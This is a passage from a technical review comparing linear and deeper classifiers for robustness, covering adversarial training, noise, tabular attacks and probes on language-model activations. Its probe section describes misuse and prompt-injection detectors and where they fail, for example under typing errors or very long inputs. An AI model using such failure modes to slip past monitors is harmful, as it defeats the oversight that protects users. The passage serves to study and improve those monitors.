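With the same λ, wider networks were more accurate but less stable. Researchers had often tuned λ on a small network and reused it on a wide one, which made the wide network less robust than it could have been. When λ was tuned for each width, the widest network was the most robust.

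The last three rows are the most relevant to separable tasks. The gain of 8.4 points under attack came with higher standard accuracy, while stability stayed at about 72 percent of inputs for all three tuned networks. Width can't produce this kind of gain on a task where a linear model is already nearly perfect.

Zhu and colleagues' findings are compatible with Wu and colleagues' because the two groups measured different things. Zhu and colleagues averaged over random directions in ordinarily trained networks, while Wu and colleagues looked for the worst direction in adversarially trained ones. Widening a network can reduce its response to typical noise while increasing its response in the most sensitive direction. Wu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the size of the loss gradient near an input, and this bound grows with the square root of the width. An upper bound can't prove that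 wide networks are less stable, but the largest gradients Wu and colleagues measured during training did grow with width.

### Small networks that fail under adversarial training

The belief that adversarial training needs large networks goes back to Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled its size and trained each version on PGD attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3. The small networks were accurate after ordinary training, but after adversarial training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks learned to classify the attacked digits.

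No attack can change the output of a network that gives the same answer for every input. If the network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10 percent, its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, under any attack. An accurate but fragile network can have a much higher loss under attack, so adversarial training favours the constant answer when a network is too small to learn a classifier with a lower loss under attack.

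A larger network, with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units, reached 98.8 percent standard accuracy and 89.3 percent accuracy under the strongest attack that Madry and colleagues reported. They explained the need for capacity with a drawing in which a straight line separates two sets of points but cuts through the squares around the points, so a robust boundary has to bend. Some arrangements of the data do require a bend, but for two round Gaussian classes the best boundary stays flat under attack.

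Some later work questioned whether the gain was real. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks resisted simple gradient attacks better but were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to find a small change that causes a misclassification. The paper attributed this to wider networks having smaller gradients, which made the simple attacks less effective. However, when Wu and colleagues increased λ along with width, their networks' accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 45.0 percent at width 1 to 53.3 percent at width 5 and 54.6 percent at width 10.

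In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) trained 26 small convolutional networks in the ordinary way, with about 10,000 to 1 million parameters each. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger networks generally did better under attack, but the benefit levelled off and some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones. The main score averaged standard accuracy and accuracy under attack, so a network could improve it without becoming more robust. When Borji divided the scores by standard accuracy, the trend remained but was weaker. Borji took the results as support for the law of robustness, but that law assumes label noise, which the experiments didn't vary.

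### Size and robustness in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence also favours larger models, though training matters at least as much. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists several models' positions on RobustBench, a public ranking of models by accuracy under attack. The top CIFAR-10 model is WideResNet-94-16, a very large network with a depth of 94 and a relative width of 16. WideResNet-70-16 appears at both number 5 and number 43, so networks of the same size can rank far apart. A much smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, is at number 9. The top models differ in both depth and width, so the ranking can't separate the effects of the two.

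Robust models still misclassify many inputs under attack. The robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison had 82 to 94 percent accuracy without an attack and 27 to 64 percent under the standard l-infinity attack.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on altered ImageNet images. The alterations included random changes, geometric masks and changes of artistic style. On average, the attack success rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for models with ten times as many parameters, and 3.2 points lower for models with ten times as much training data. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these trends don't isolate the effect of size. The attacks had no size limit and didn't use the model's gradients, so the results are closer to a measure of robustness to distribution shift than of worst-case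 accuracy.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adversarially trained spam classifiers built on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. All were at least 90 percent accurate beforehand. The goal was to keep the attack's success rate at or below 10 percent without losing more than 2 points of accuracy. The computation required grew as the model's size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. The required computation fell from about 0.3 percent of the pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. But no model reached the goal when trained with a weaker attack that used random tokens. The experiment supports the view that larger models need relatively less computation for adversarial training, but it doesn't compare the networks with a linear spam filter.

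### Design choices under Gaussian noise

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent survey of robustness to random noise, concludes that model size mattered much less than patch size and input image size. The survey ranked 1,174 pretrained vision models by ImageNet accuracy, added Gaussian noise to the images, and ranked the models again, counting a model as robust if it gained places. Vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches before processing it, gained more places when the patches were larger and the input image was smaller.

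That conclusion depends on using ranks. The models below come from one family with the same general training method and image size:

| Model and patch width | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 16 pixels | 75.5% | 40.3% | 111 |
| Small, 16 pixels | 81.4% | 62.4% | 165 |
| Base, 16 pixels | 84.5% | 71.2% | 65 |
| Large, 16 pixels | 85.8% | 76.6% | 86 |
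| Base, 32 pixels | 80.7% | 65.3% | 327 |

The base model with larger patches rose the most places in the ranking, but it started from a lower rank and so had more room to rise. It was less accurate in noise than the base model with smaller patches. Accuracy in noise differed by 36 points between the tiny and large models.

Kim and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on five smaller datasets, where they could change one design choice at a time. Larger filters in the first layer and smaller images improved accuracy on noisy images. Replacing max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small window, with average pooling also helped. The pooling change raised accuracy on noisy aircraft photographs from 27.3 to 43.1 percent, but on noisy bird photographs only from 26.1 to 26.8 percent.

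Averaging k² pixels with independent noise reduces the noise variance to 1/k² of a single pixel's. Kim and colleagues prove that filters which smooth the image reduce noise at this rate, so doubling a filter's width cuts the noise energy to about a quarter. Max pooling tends to select pixels that noise has made brighter, so it adds an upward bias.

The survey also found that vision transformers trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, were less robust to noise than those trained on labels. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way CLIP models rescale pixels, which can raise a bound on worst-case sensitivity by a factor of up to 1.91. None of these factors is depth, and a linear classifier could also use averaging and rescaling because both are linear operations.

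### Adversarial training of a linear model

Adversarial training is simpler for a linear model because the worst attack has an exact formula. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to c, and leave out the constant b. The adversarial logistic loss is the sum over training examples of

the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c of ln(1 + exp(−y w·(x + δ))).

As in Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, the worst change is δ = −cy sign(w), which lowers y w·x by c‖w‖₁. The loss for each example is therefore exactly

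ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + c‖w‖₁)).

A linear baseline can be trained on this formula without any search for attacks. For a network, PGD only approximates the maximum.

In the two-point task, with (1, 0.1) positive and (−1, −0.1) negative, set c = 0.5. Under attack, the correct output y w·x falls to

w1 + 0.1w2 − 0.5(|w1| + |w2|).

Any weight on the second coordinate lowers this value, so adversarial training favours sign(x1) over the tilted rule that ordinary training learns.

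Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved more generally that gradient descent on this loss converges in direction to the robust maximum-margin direction, which is the weight vector of length 1 that maximizes the smallest value of y w·x − c‖w‖₁ over the training examples. This is also the ordinary maximum-margin direction for an enlarged training set that contains every permitted change to every example. The theorem holds for any constant step size if a hyperplane separates the enlarged set. An earlier proof needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d.

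The direction converges slowly. After t steps, its distance from the final direction is at most of order ln ln t / ln t, and Feng and Paudice give a two-point example where this rate is exact in the limit. After a million steps, the formula gives about 0.19, or an angle of roughly 11 degrees. They also show that for any attack size and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss stays above a fixed positive level. As with ordinary training, stopping too early can make a linear baseline look less robust than it could be.

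### Linear and deep models on the same task

A direct test would compare a linear model with a deep network on a linearly separable task, giving both the same adversarial training and varying only depth. Each study below lacks at least one of these elements. The closest results on MNIST come from two separate experiments. Madry and colleagues' network classified at least 89 percent of digits correctly when each pixel could change by 0.3, while Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression misclassified 99 percent of 3s and 7s when each pixel could change by 0.25. Only the network had adversarial training, so the difference can't be attributed to depth.

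Fawzi and colleagues used ordinary training for every model in their comparison on 4s and 5s. Besides the quadratic and cubic classifiers, they tested a model that compares a new image with stored examples and gives most weight to the closest ones. This model was accurate and highly robust when its range of comparison was narrow. Its boundary is curved but it isn't layered, so the result supports a benefit from nonlinearity but not from depth.

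In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016), an attacker had to change MNIST images beyond recognition to fool networks with one or three layers, while digits that fooled logistic regression often remained readable. In a second experiment, where every feature was 0 or 1, the researchers retrained several models on attacked examples. All became much more robust, but a three-layer network was less robust than logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and naive Bayes.

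Linear models are often nearly as accurate as networks on tabular data, where each column is a separate measurement. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) attacked logistic regression, a small network and two transformers on 11 datasets after ordinary training. On Adult, a set of census records, logistic regression and the small network were both 83 percent accurate and were easier to attack than the transformers. One transformer had the same accuracy, so better classification doesn't explain its advantage under attack. The small network had no similar advantage over logistic regression, which suggests that the transformers' design mattered more than having hidden layers.

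The breast cancer dataset used by He and colleagues is closer to linearly separable. Logistic regression classified 107 of 114 test cases correctly, the small network and one transformer 111 each, and the other transformer 103. But they trained every model for 20 passes in batches of 512, and the dataset has only 398 training examples, so each model made only 20 weight updates, too few to train the linear baseline well.

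*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to training each model the same way. It uses loan records to compare logistic regression, a network with layers of 150 units, and a transformer. The attacks change only features an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income and debt. The scores below give the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default, so random ranking would score 0.5.

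| Training and test | Logistic regression | Network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.905 |
| Ordinary training, PGD attack | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.868 |
| Ordinary training, random extreme values | 0.861 | 0.855 | 0.864 |
| Training and test with random extreme values | 0.863 | 0.873 | 0.879 |

After ordinary training, the network was slightly better than logistic regression under attack and slightly worse when random features jumped to extreme values. Training on such values helped the two deeper models by 0.015 to 0.018 but barely changed the linear one. This is modest evidence that nonlinear models can make better use of noisy training data. However, all three models were only about 82 percent accurate, so the task isn't separable.

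The results after PGD training are harder to interpret. The scores under attack rose to 0.948 for logistic regression, 0.959 for the network and 0.976 for the transformer, all higher than the same models' scores without an attack. For logistic regression, the share of defaults it detected rose from 74.5 percent on unaltered records to 89.9 percent on attacked ones. An attack computed for that linear model could only make its defaults look safer, so the test attacks were probably computed for a different model. The attacks also changed only the defaults, so a model could learn to treat the alteration itself as a sign of default. The transformer's higher score may therefore reflect better detection of altered records rather than greater robustness.

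## Linear and deeper classifiers on language-model activations

Developers of language models now have to choose between linear and deeper classifiers when they build probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations to detect a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is true. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model produces, several thousand for every token (a word or part of a word). The model computes them anyway, so a probe needs little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports probes that detected misuse about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

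The language model is itself a deep network, and its activations often make a property nearly linearly separable. A linear probe then scores well on ordinary text, but it is an open question whether adding layers to the probe would keep it accurate when the text changes. A perfect fit to the training set is weak evidence that the property is linearly separable. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so by Cover's count a hyperplane can fit any labelling of 4,097 activations in general position.

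### How probes read activations

A linear probe computes w·x + b for an activation x. Only movement along w changes this score, as Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from the same bases. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Even so, the probes' AUROC fell by no more than 0.015 on either of two test sets. (AUROC measures how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones, with 0.5 for guessing.)

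A multilayer probe is a small ReLU network, often with a single hidden layer of about 100 units.

A text has many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them. The simplest choice is to use only the last token, whose activation already carries some information from the earlier ones. Another is to average the scores of all tokens. For a linear probe this gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so the probe remains linear however many tokens it reads. An attention probe learns the weights of the average. Its score is the sum over tokens of

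aⱼ(v·xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / [the sum of exp(q·xᵢ) over all tokens],

and training sets both q and v. The weights aⱼ depend on the activations, so an attention probe is nonlinear even without a hidden layer. Kramár and colleagues also pass each activation through a small multilayer network first. Other probes keep only the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text.

A probe that beats a linear one may therefore have more layers, use more of the input, or both. It may also have been trained on more varied data.

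### More layers on the same activations

Ordinary typing errors directly test whether extra layers improve robustness on a task that a linear probe already does almost perfectly. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B activations to separate malicious from harmless messages, using 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets. A linear probe on the last token of the user's message had an AUROC of 0.998 on new messages from the same datasets. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of harmless messages, it detected 97.4 percent of malicious ones.

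They then added about three small typing errors to each message. Detection at the same false alarm rate fell by 12.0 points for the linear probe and 12.5 points for a probe with 100 hidden ReLU units on the same token. This difference is well within the variation between test folds. The two probes had somewhat different training settings, but there is no sign that the hidden layer helped.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, used linear probes to detect whether the latest tool result given to an AI agent contains instructions planted by an outsider. The hardest test used task types, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from training. On this test, linear probes on the best layer of each of eight language models had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979. Dong and colleagues report consistently strong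 results with other probe architectures as well, so a linear probe didn't need extra layers to perform well under this shift.

On harder tasks, a linear probe scores well below the maximum, so a deeper probe may do better simply by classifying more accurately rather than by being more robust. Results on these tasks are therefore only indirect evidence about separable ones. One example is ProbeDrift, an evaluation from *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026), in which probes predict how correct a language model's answers are. A probe scores 1 if it ranks the answers perfectly and 0 if its ranking is no better than random. In the comparison of architectures, every probe used activations from the middle layer. The figures below are averages over two language models and three question-answering datasets. In the "other datasets" column, probes were trained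 on a mixture that excludes the test dataset, and in the "another task" column, they were trained only on summaries.

| Probe | Trained on same dataset | Trained on other datasets | Trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact least squares | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, least squares with a penalty on large weights | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
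| Multilayer, 2 layers | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Multilayer, 4 layers | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Multilayer, 5 layers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Transformer, 1 layer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Going from two layers to five made little difference. The linear probe trained by gradient descent scored 0.05 lower than the four-layer probe on other datasets and 0.01 higher on another task. Stacey and colleagues trained the four-layer probe on one language model with five random seeds, and its scores under these two shifts had standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05, so gaps of this size are weak evidence that either probe is more robust.

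How the linear probe was trained mattered more than depth. The probes fitted by exact least squares lost most of their score under shift. Each probe had only 1,800 training examples, fewer than the number of activations per token in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two language models, so least squares can fit every training target exactly, including its noise. That would explain why penalising large weights recovered part of the lost score, though Stacey and colleagues don't test this explanation. Comparing deeper classifiers with only the least-squares probe would have made depth seem responsible for a gain that mostly came from better training.

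Linear probes also scored well below a perfect AUROC in a study of medical questions. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) paired each of 500 exam questions with a right and a wrong answer and had a language model rewrite the pairs in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, clinical notes and casual internet language. They trained probes on the textbook style to tell right answers from wrong ones in four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Average AUROC was 0.775 on new questions in the textbook style and about 0.095 lower on the same questions in the other three styles.

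A probe with 128 hidden units, applied to the same layer, raised AUROC by an average of 0.037 over the linear probe. The two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations of language model and style. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the hidden layer adds nothing meaningful. That may be too strong, because each test had only 200 examples and, as they say elsewhere, overlapping intervals don't show that two results are equal. The average gain also doesn't show whether the hidden layer reduced the drop between styles or raised scores in every style.

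On clinical notes, the hardest style, a simpler linear rule had an AUROC 0.070 higher than that of the logistic regression probe. Its weight vector is the difference between the average activations of right and wrong answers, which gives the best rule for two round Gaussian classes of equal size. As in ProbeDrift, a different linear probe provided some of the robustness that the first seemed to lack.

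Whether a hidden layer helps on ordinary data depends partly on the number of examples. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared linear and multilayer probes on two datasets, using 12 combinations of language model and condition for each. The multilayer probe was worse in 11 of the 12 on the dataset with 565 examples, but better in all 12 on a different task with 15,384 examples, by 0.007 to 0.032 on an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, likewise found that multilayer probes for false answers sometimes did much worse than linear ones where one class had few examples. Neither comparison tested the probes under distribution shift.

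A linear probe can also miss information that a multilayer probe recovers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations recorded before a language model began its answer to predict whether the answer would be right. Multilayer probes added little or nothing under standard settings, but for one model set to reason at length they reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for linear probes. Because the linear probe was far from perfect, this is evidence that extra capacity helps on a task that isn't linearly separable.

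### More of the input

In the typo study, the choice of tokens mattered far more than the hidden layer. David and colleagues tested one set of typing errors clustered near the end of the message and a heavier set scattered throughout it. The table shows how many percentage points of detection each probe lost.

| Probe | Tokens read | Clustered errors | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last | 12.0 | 6.9 |
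| Multilayer | Last | 12.5 | not reported |
| Linear, averaged | Last 16 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, averaged | All | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Multilayer with attention | All | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Multilayer with maximum | All | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A typing error changes the activations most at the affected word, and the effect fades over the next ten or so tokens. Averaging over 16 tokens in a linear probe therefore removed most of the damage from clustered errors. With scattered errors, the multilayer probe that averaged over the whole message did worst. The attention probe had a hidden layer of the same size but lost only 3.8 points, so the difference between these two came from how they combined tokens.

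Changing the source of the messages reduced accuracy more than the typing errors did. David and colleagues trained each probe on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy fell from over 99 percent to 77.5 percent for the linear probe on the last token, 80.0 percent for the linear probe on 16 tokens, 79.8 percent for the averaged multilayer probe, 81.0 percent for the attention probe, and 82.1 percent for the maximum probe. The results varied much more with the dataset than with the probe.

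In ProbeDrift, too, the probe's input mattered more than its depth. When trained and tested on the same dataset, a four-layer probe scored almost the same using the average over the answer's tokens (0.58) as using only the last token (0.57). When trained on another task, it scored 0.25 with the average and 0.09 with the last token. Taking the average from the language model's last layer instead of its middle layer lowered the 0.25 to −0.05, slightly worse than random.

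Reading more of the text can help a probe even without a distribution shift. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final answer that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, would give to multiple-choice questions. An attention probe was right 88.0 percent of the time and a linear probe 31.9 percent. But the learned pooling that attention probes use isn't always better. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that attention probes did consistently worse than averaged linear probes on one kind of transformed activation when the classes were unbalanced, but about equally well on standard activations.

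The pooling rule can decide the outcome, most clearly when inputs shift from short to very long. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, while the long test inputs ran up to a million tokens. They chose each probe's threshold using separate short data.

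| Probe | Long inputs in training | Missed, short inputs | Missed, long inputs | False alarms, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | no | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | no | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | no | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | no | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention | yes | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The linear probe wasn't close to perfect even on short inputs, so these results are also only indirect evidence about separable tasks. But the first two rows show the effect of the pooling rule unusually clearly, because both probes are linear classifiers trained on averages. At test time, the first uses the overall average, while the second uses the highest value of a running average that gives most weight to the latest tokens. With this change, the miss rate on long inputs fell from 99.1 to 1.7 percent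 without any added layer.

The change also raised false alarms from 0.5 to 13.6 percent, since a longer input has more chances to produce one high score. The second probe's overall error, which gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, was 8.6 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for the first. The attention probe with 10-token windows had an overall error of 2.6 percent. Its advantage over the linear probes could come from the learned weights, the windows or the hidden layers, because it differs from them in all three. The ordinary attention probe also has hidden layers but still missed 87.9 percent on long inputs, so hidden layers alone weren't enough.

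### More varied training data

The two ordinary attention probes in the last table have the same architecture and differ only in their training data. Adding long inputs to the training data reduced the miss rate on long inputs from 87.9 to 1.3 percent, with a small rise in false alarms. The probe therefore already had enough capacity for long inputs but lacked examples of them. Training with long inputs took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The windowed probe, trained without long inputs, had an overall error of 2.6 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for the ordinary probe trained with them.

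More varied training data also helped linear probes that used a single token. David and colleagues retrained their single-token probe on messages with random combinations of typing errors. The clustered errors then reduced its detection by 3.7 points instead of 12.0, and its detection on clean messages did not fall. A probe that averaged over 16 tokens had lost even less, though it was trained only on clean messages.

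Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe on all four writing styles, using the same number of questions as before. AUROC rose by an average of 0.061 on the three styles other than textbook and fell by at most 0.03 on textbook questions. The hidden layer's average gain was 0.037, but this average includes the textbook style, so the two gains aren't exactly comparable. They didn't report a multilayer probe trained on all four styles, which would show whether extra capacity is more useful when the training data are varied.

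More varied training data helped less when it didn't include the kind of text used in the test. Stacey and colleagues trained four-layer probes on 1,800 summaries and tested them on short answers to questions. Using summaries from three datasets instead of one raised the score from 0.32 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.21 to 0.30 for Gemma-2-9B. Probes trained on the test dataset's own training examples scored much higher, at 0.63 and 0.58 respectively. Dong and colleagues expanded the training data for their linear probes from one combination of task type, attack and agent instructions to eight. On the 753-billion-parameter model GLM-5.2, this raised AUROC on entirely new combinations only from 0.944 to 0.949.

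## Whether robustness should outweigh a small gain in accuracy

Two classifiers can both be almost perfect on a test set, with one slightly more accurate and the other more robust. The usual argument for deploying the robust one has three premises:

1. Near the ceiling, gaps in standard accuracy are tiny or within sampling error.
2. The inputs that a classifier meets in use differ from the test inputs.
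3. Robustness tests predict which classifier will fail on those inputs.

If all three hold, the more robust model is the better choice, and it can as easily be linear as deep. But each of the three has serious exceptions.

### How much a small gap in accuracy means

If a classifier's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n test items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 99.5 percent accuracy and 1,000 items, this is 0.22 percentage points. That classifier makes about five errors, and one with 99.9 percent accuracy makes about one. If they never fail on the same item, they differ on six items, split five to one. Six tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 22 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that either model is more accurate. With 10,000 items and the same error rates, the split would be 50 to 10, which a fair coin would almost never produce.

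In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained four linear classifiers to separate real from fake news and tested them on 7,766 articles. The best two differed in correctness on only 19 articles, with one right on 11 and the other on 8, which is too small a difference to show which was better.

Differences between training runs add more uncertainty. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulates comparisons of medical imaging models and finds that claiming one model beats another requires more evidence when this variation is included.

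But a small gap in percentage points can matter a great deal when positives are rare. Suppose a monitor reads a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and catches every harmful one. If it classifies 99 percent of the harmless messages correctly, it raises 9,990 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 11 is genuine. At 99.9 percent, it raises 999 false alarms, and about half of all alarms are genuine. Standard accuracy is a poor measure here, since a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9 percent of the time. The first premise is a good reason to ignore gaps that a test can't resolve, but not to ignore a tenfold difference in errors that a large test has established.

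### How many inputs have to shift

Suppose model A is 99.9 percent accurate on ordinary inputs and 80 percent accurate on shifted ones, while model B scores 99.5 and 95 percent. If a share q of the inputs in use are shifted, the error rates in percent are

A: 0.1(1 − q) + 20q

B: 0.5(1 − q) + 5q.

They are equal when q = 0.4/15.4, or about 2.6 percent. Above that share, B makes fewer errors.

| Share of shifted inputs | Errors of A per 100,000 inputs | Errors of B per 100,000 inputs |
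|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 545 |
| 2.6% | 617 | 617 |
| 10% | 2,090 | 950 |

In general, the break-even share is g/(g + h), where g is A's lead on ordinary inputs and h is B's lead on shifted ones. It is low here because B's lead is so large. If A scored 93 percent on shifted inputs instead of 80, the break-even share would be 17 percent. The share also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. With the original accuracies, it rises to 21 percent if an error on an ordinary input is ten times as harmful as one on a shifted input, and falls to 0.3 percent if the error on the shifted input is ten times as harmful.

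The second premise therefore needs a number that is usually unknown. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) argues that because the real-world frequency of damaged images is uncertain, a training method should preserve accuracy while it improves robustness. The share of unusual inputs can vary a lot even within one dataset. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports that in CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, 6.25 percent of one evaluation pool and 18.18 percent of the official test mixture fall outside the assistant's scope. With a break-even share of 17 percent, those two figures would lead to opposite choices.

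A team can estimate the share of shifted inputs after deployment by checking a sample of live inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a true share of 2.6 percent, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, which is good enough for many decisions. This works only if the checkers can recognise a shifted input, and the share may change afterwards.

### What stress tests add to standard accuracy

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the best evidence that standard accuracy isn't enough. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from a much bigger image collection. They tested all of them on damaged images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual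 settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

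The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted which copies would do well on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that are equally accurate on ordinary data but behave differently elsewhere.

The same experiment casts some doubt on the third premise. A copy's accuracy on one kind of damage was also only weakly correlated with its accuracy on another, and the confidence intervals for these correlations included zero. A team that picked the copy with the best accuracy on blurred images would therefore have learned little about its accuracy on pixelated ones.

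Linear models are underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. Many genetic variants are near-duplicates of one another, and each predictor used a different selection of them. The predictors performed about equally well on new British patients but varied far more on non-British ones, and the rank correlation between their performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

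The damaged images come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for testing image classifiers under everyday conditions instead of attacks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it. The benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and compression, at five levels of severity. The paper's results give some support to simply choosing the more accurate model. From AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50, error on ordinary images fell from 43.5 to 23.9 percent, and average error on corrupted images fell to 77 percent of AlexNet's. The extra error caused by corruption barely changed, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy on ordinary images explained most of the improvement on corrupted ones.

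### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, made the broadest case for relying on standard accuracy. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. On many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line when plotted by Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which stretches the scale near 100 percent. The line explained 99.7 percent of the variance for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version, and 98.4 percent for satellite images from later years. Logistic regression and other older methods lay on the same lines as deep networks, so depth improved accuracy under shift only as much as its gain on ordinary data predicted.

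A short calculation shows where such a line can come from. For the two round Gaussian classes from earlier, with centres ±μ and standard deviation σ, a linear rule with weights w is correct with probability Φ(w·μ / (σ‖w‖₂)). If a shift multiplies the centres by α and the standard deviation by γ, it multiplies the quantity inside Φ by α/γ for every linear rule. Miller and colleagues also let the centres move in a random direction, but this hardly matters in high dimensions because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed w.

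With α/γ = 0.7, a model that is 99.9 percent accurate on ordinary data scores 98.5 percent after the shift, and one that is 99.5 percent accurate scores 96.4 percent. The more accurate model's lead grows from 0.4 to 2.1 points, so it does better at every value of q. Models A and B in the break-even case can't both lie on such a line, so anyone who prefers B has to believe that the shift is one of the exceptions.

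Miller and colleagues found exceptions to the linear relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. In Camelyon17, a tumour-detection task, models with 95 percent ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on tissue images from a new hospital. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the linear fit explained only 44 percent of the variance, but this rose to 93 percent when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images. The theory predicts this, since noise of equal size in every direction swamps the directions in which the data vary little and hardly affects the others. The relation also fails when an adversary knows the model, because the direction of the shift is then no longer random. Standard accuracy therefore predicts both noise accuracy and worst-case accuracy badly, and a tester has to measure them separately.

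The findings of Miller and of D'Amour are compatible. Miller and colleagues compared models across a wide range of accuracies, where a line can explain nearly all the variation, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same accuracy, which left only the scatter around the line. In percentage points, two nearly perfect classifiers for a separable task look more like the models D'Amour and colleagues compared. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, however, 99.5 and 99.9 percent are about as far apart as 50 and 70 percent, so a reliable difference of that size shouldn't be dismissed.

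### Shortcuts that break the line

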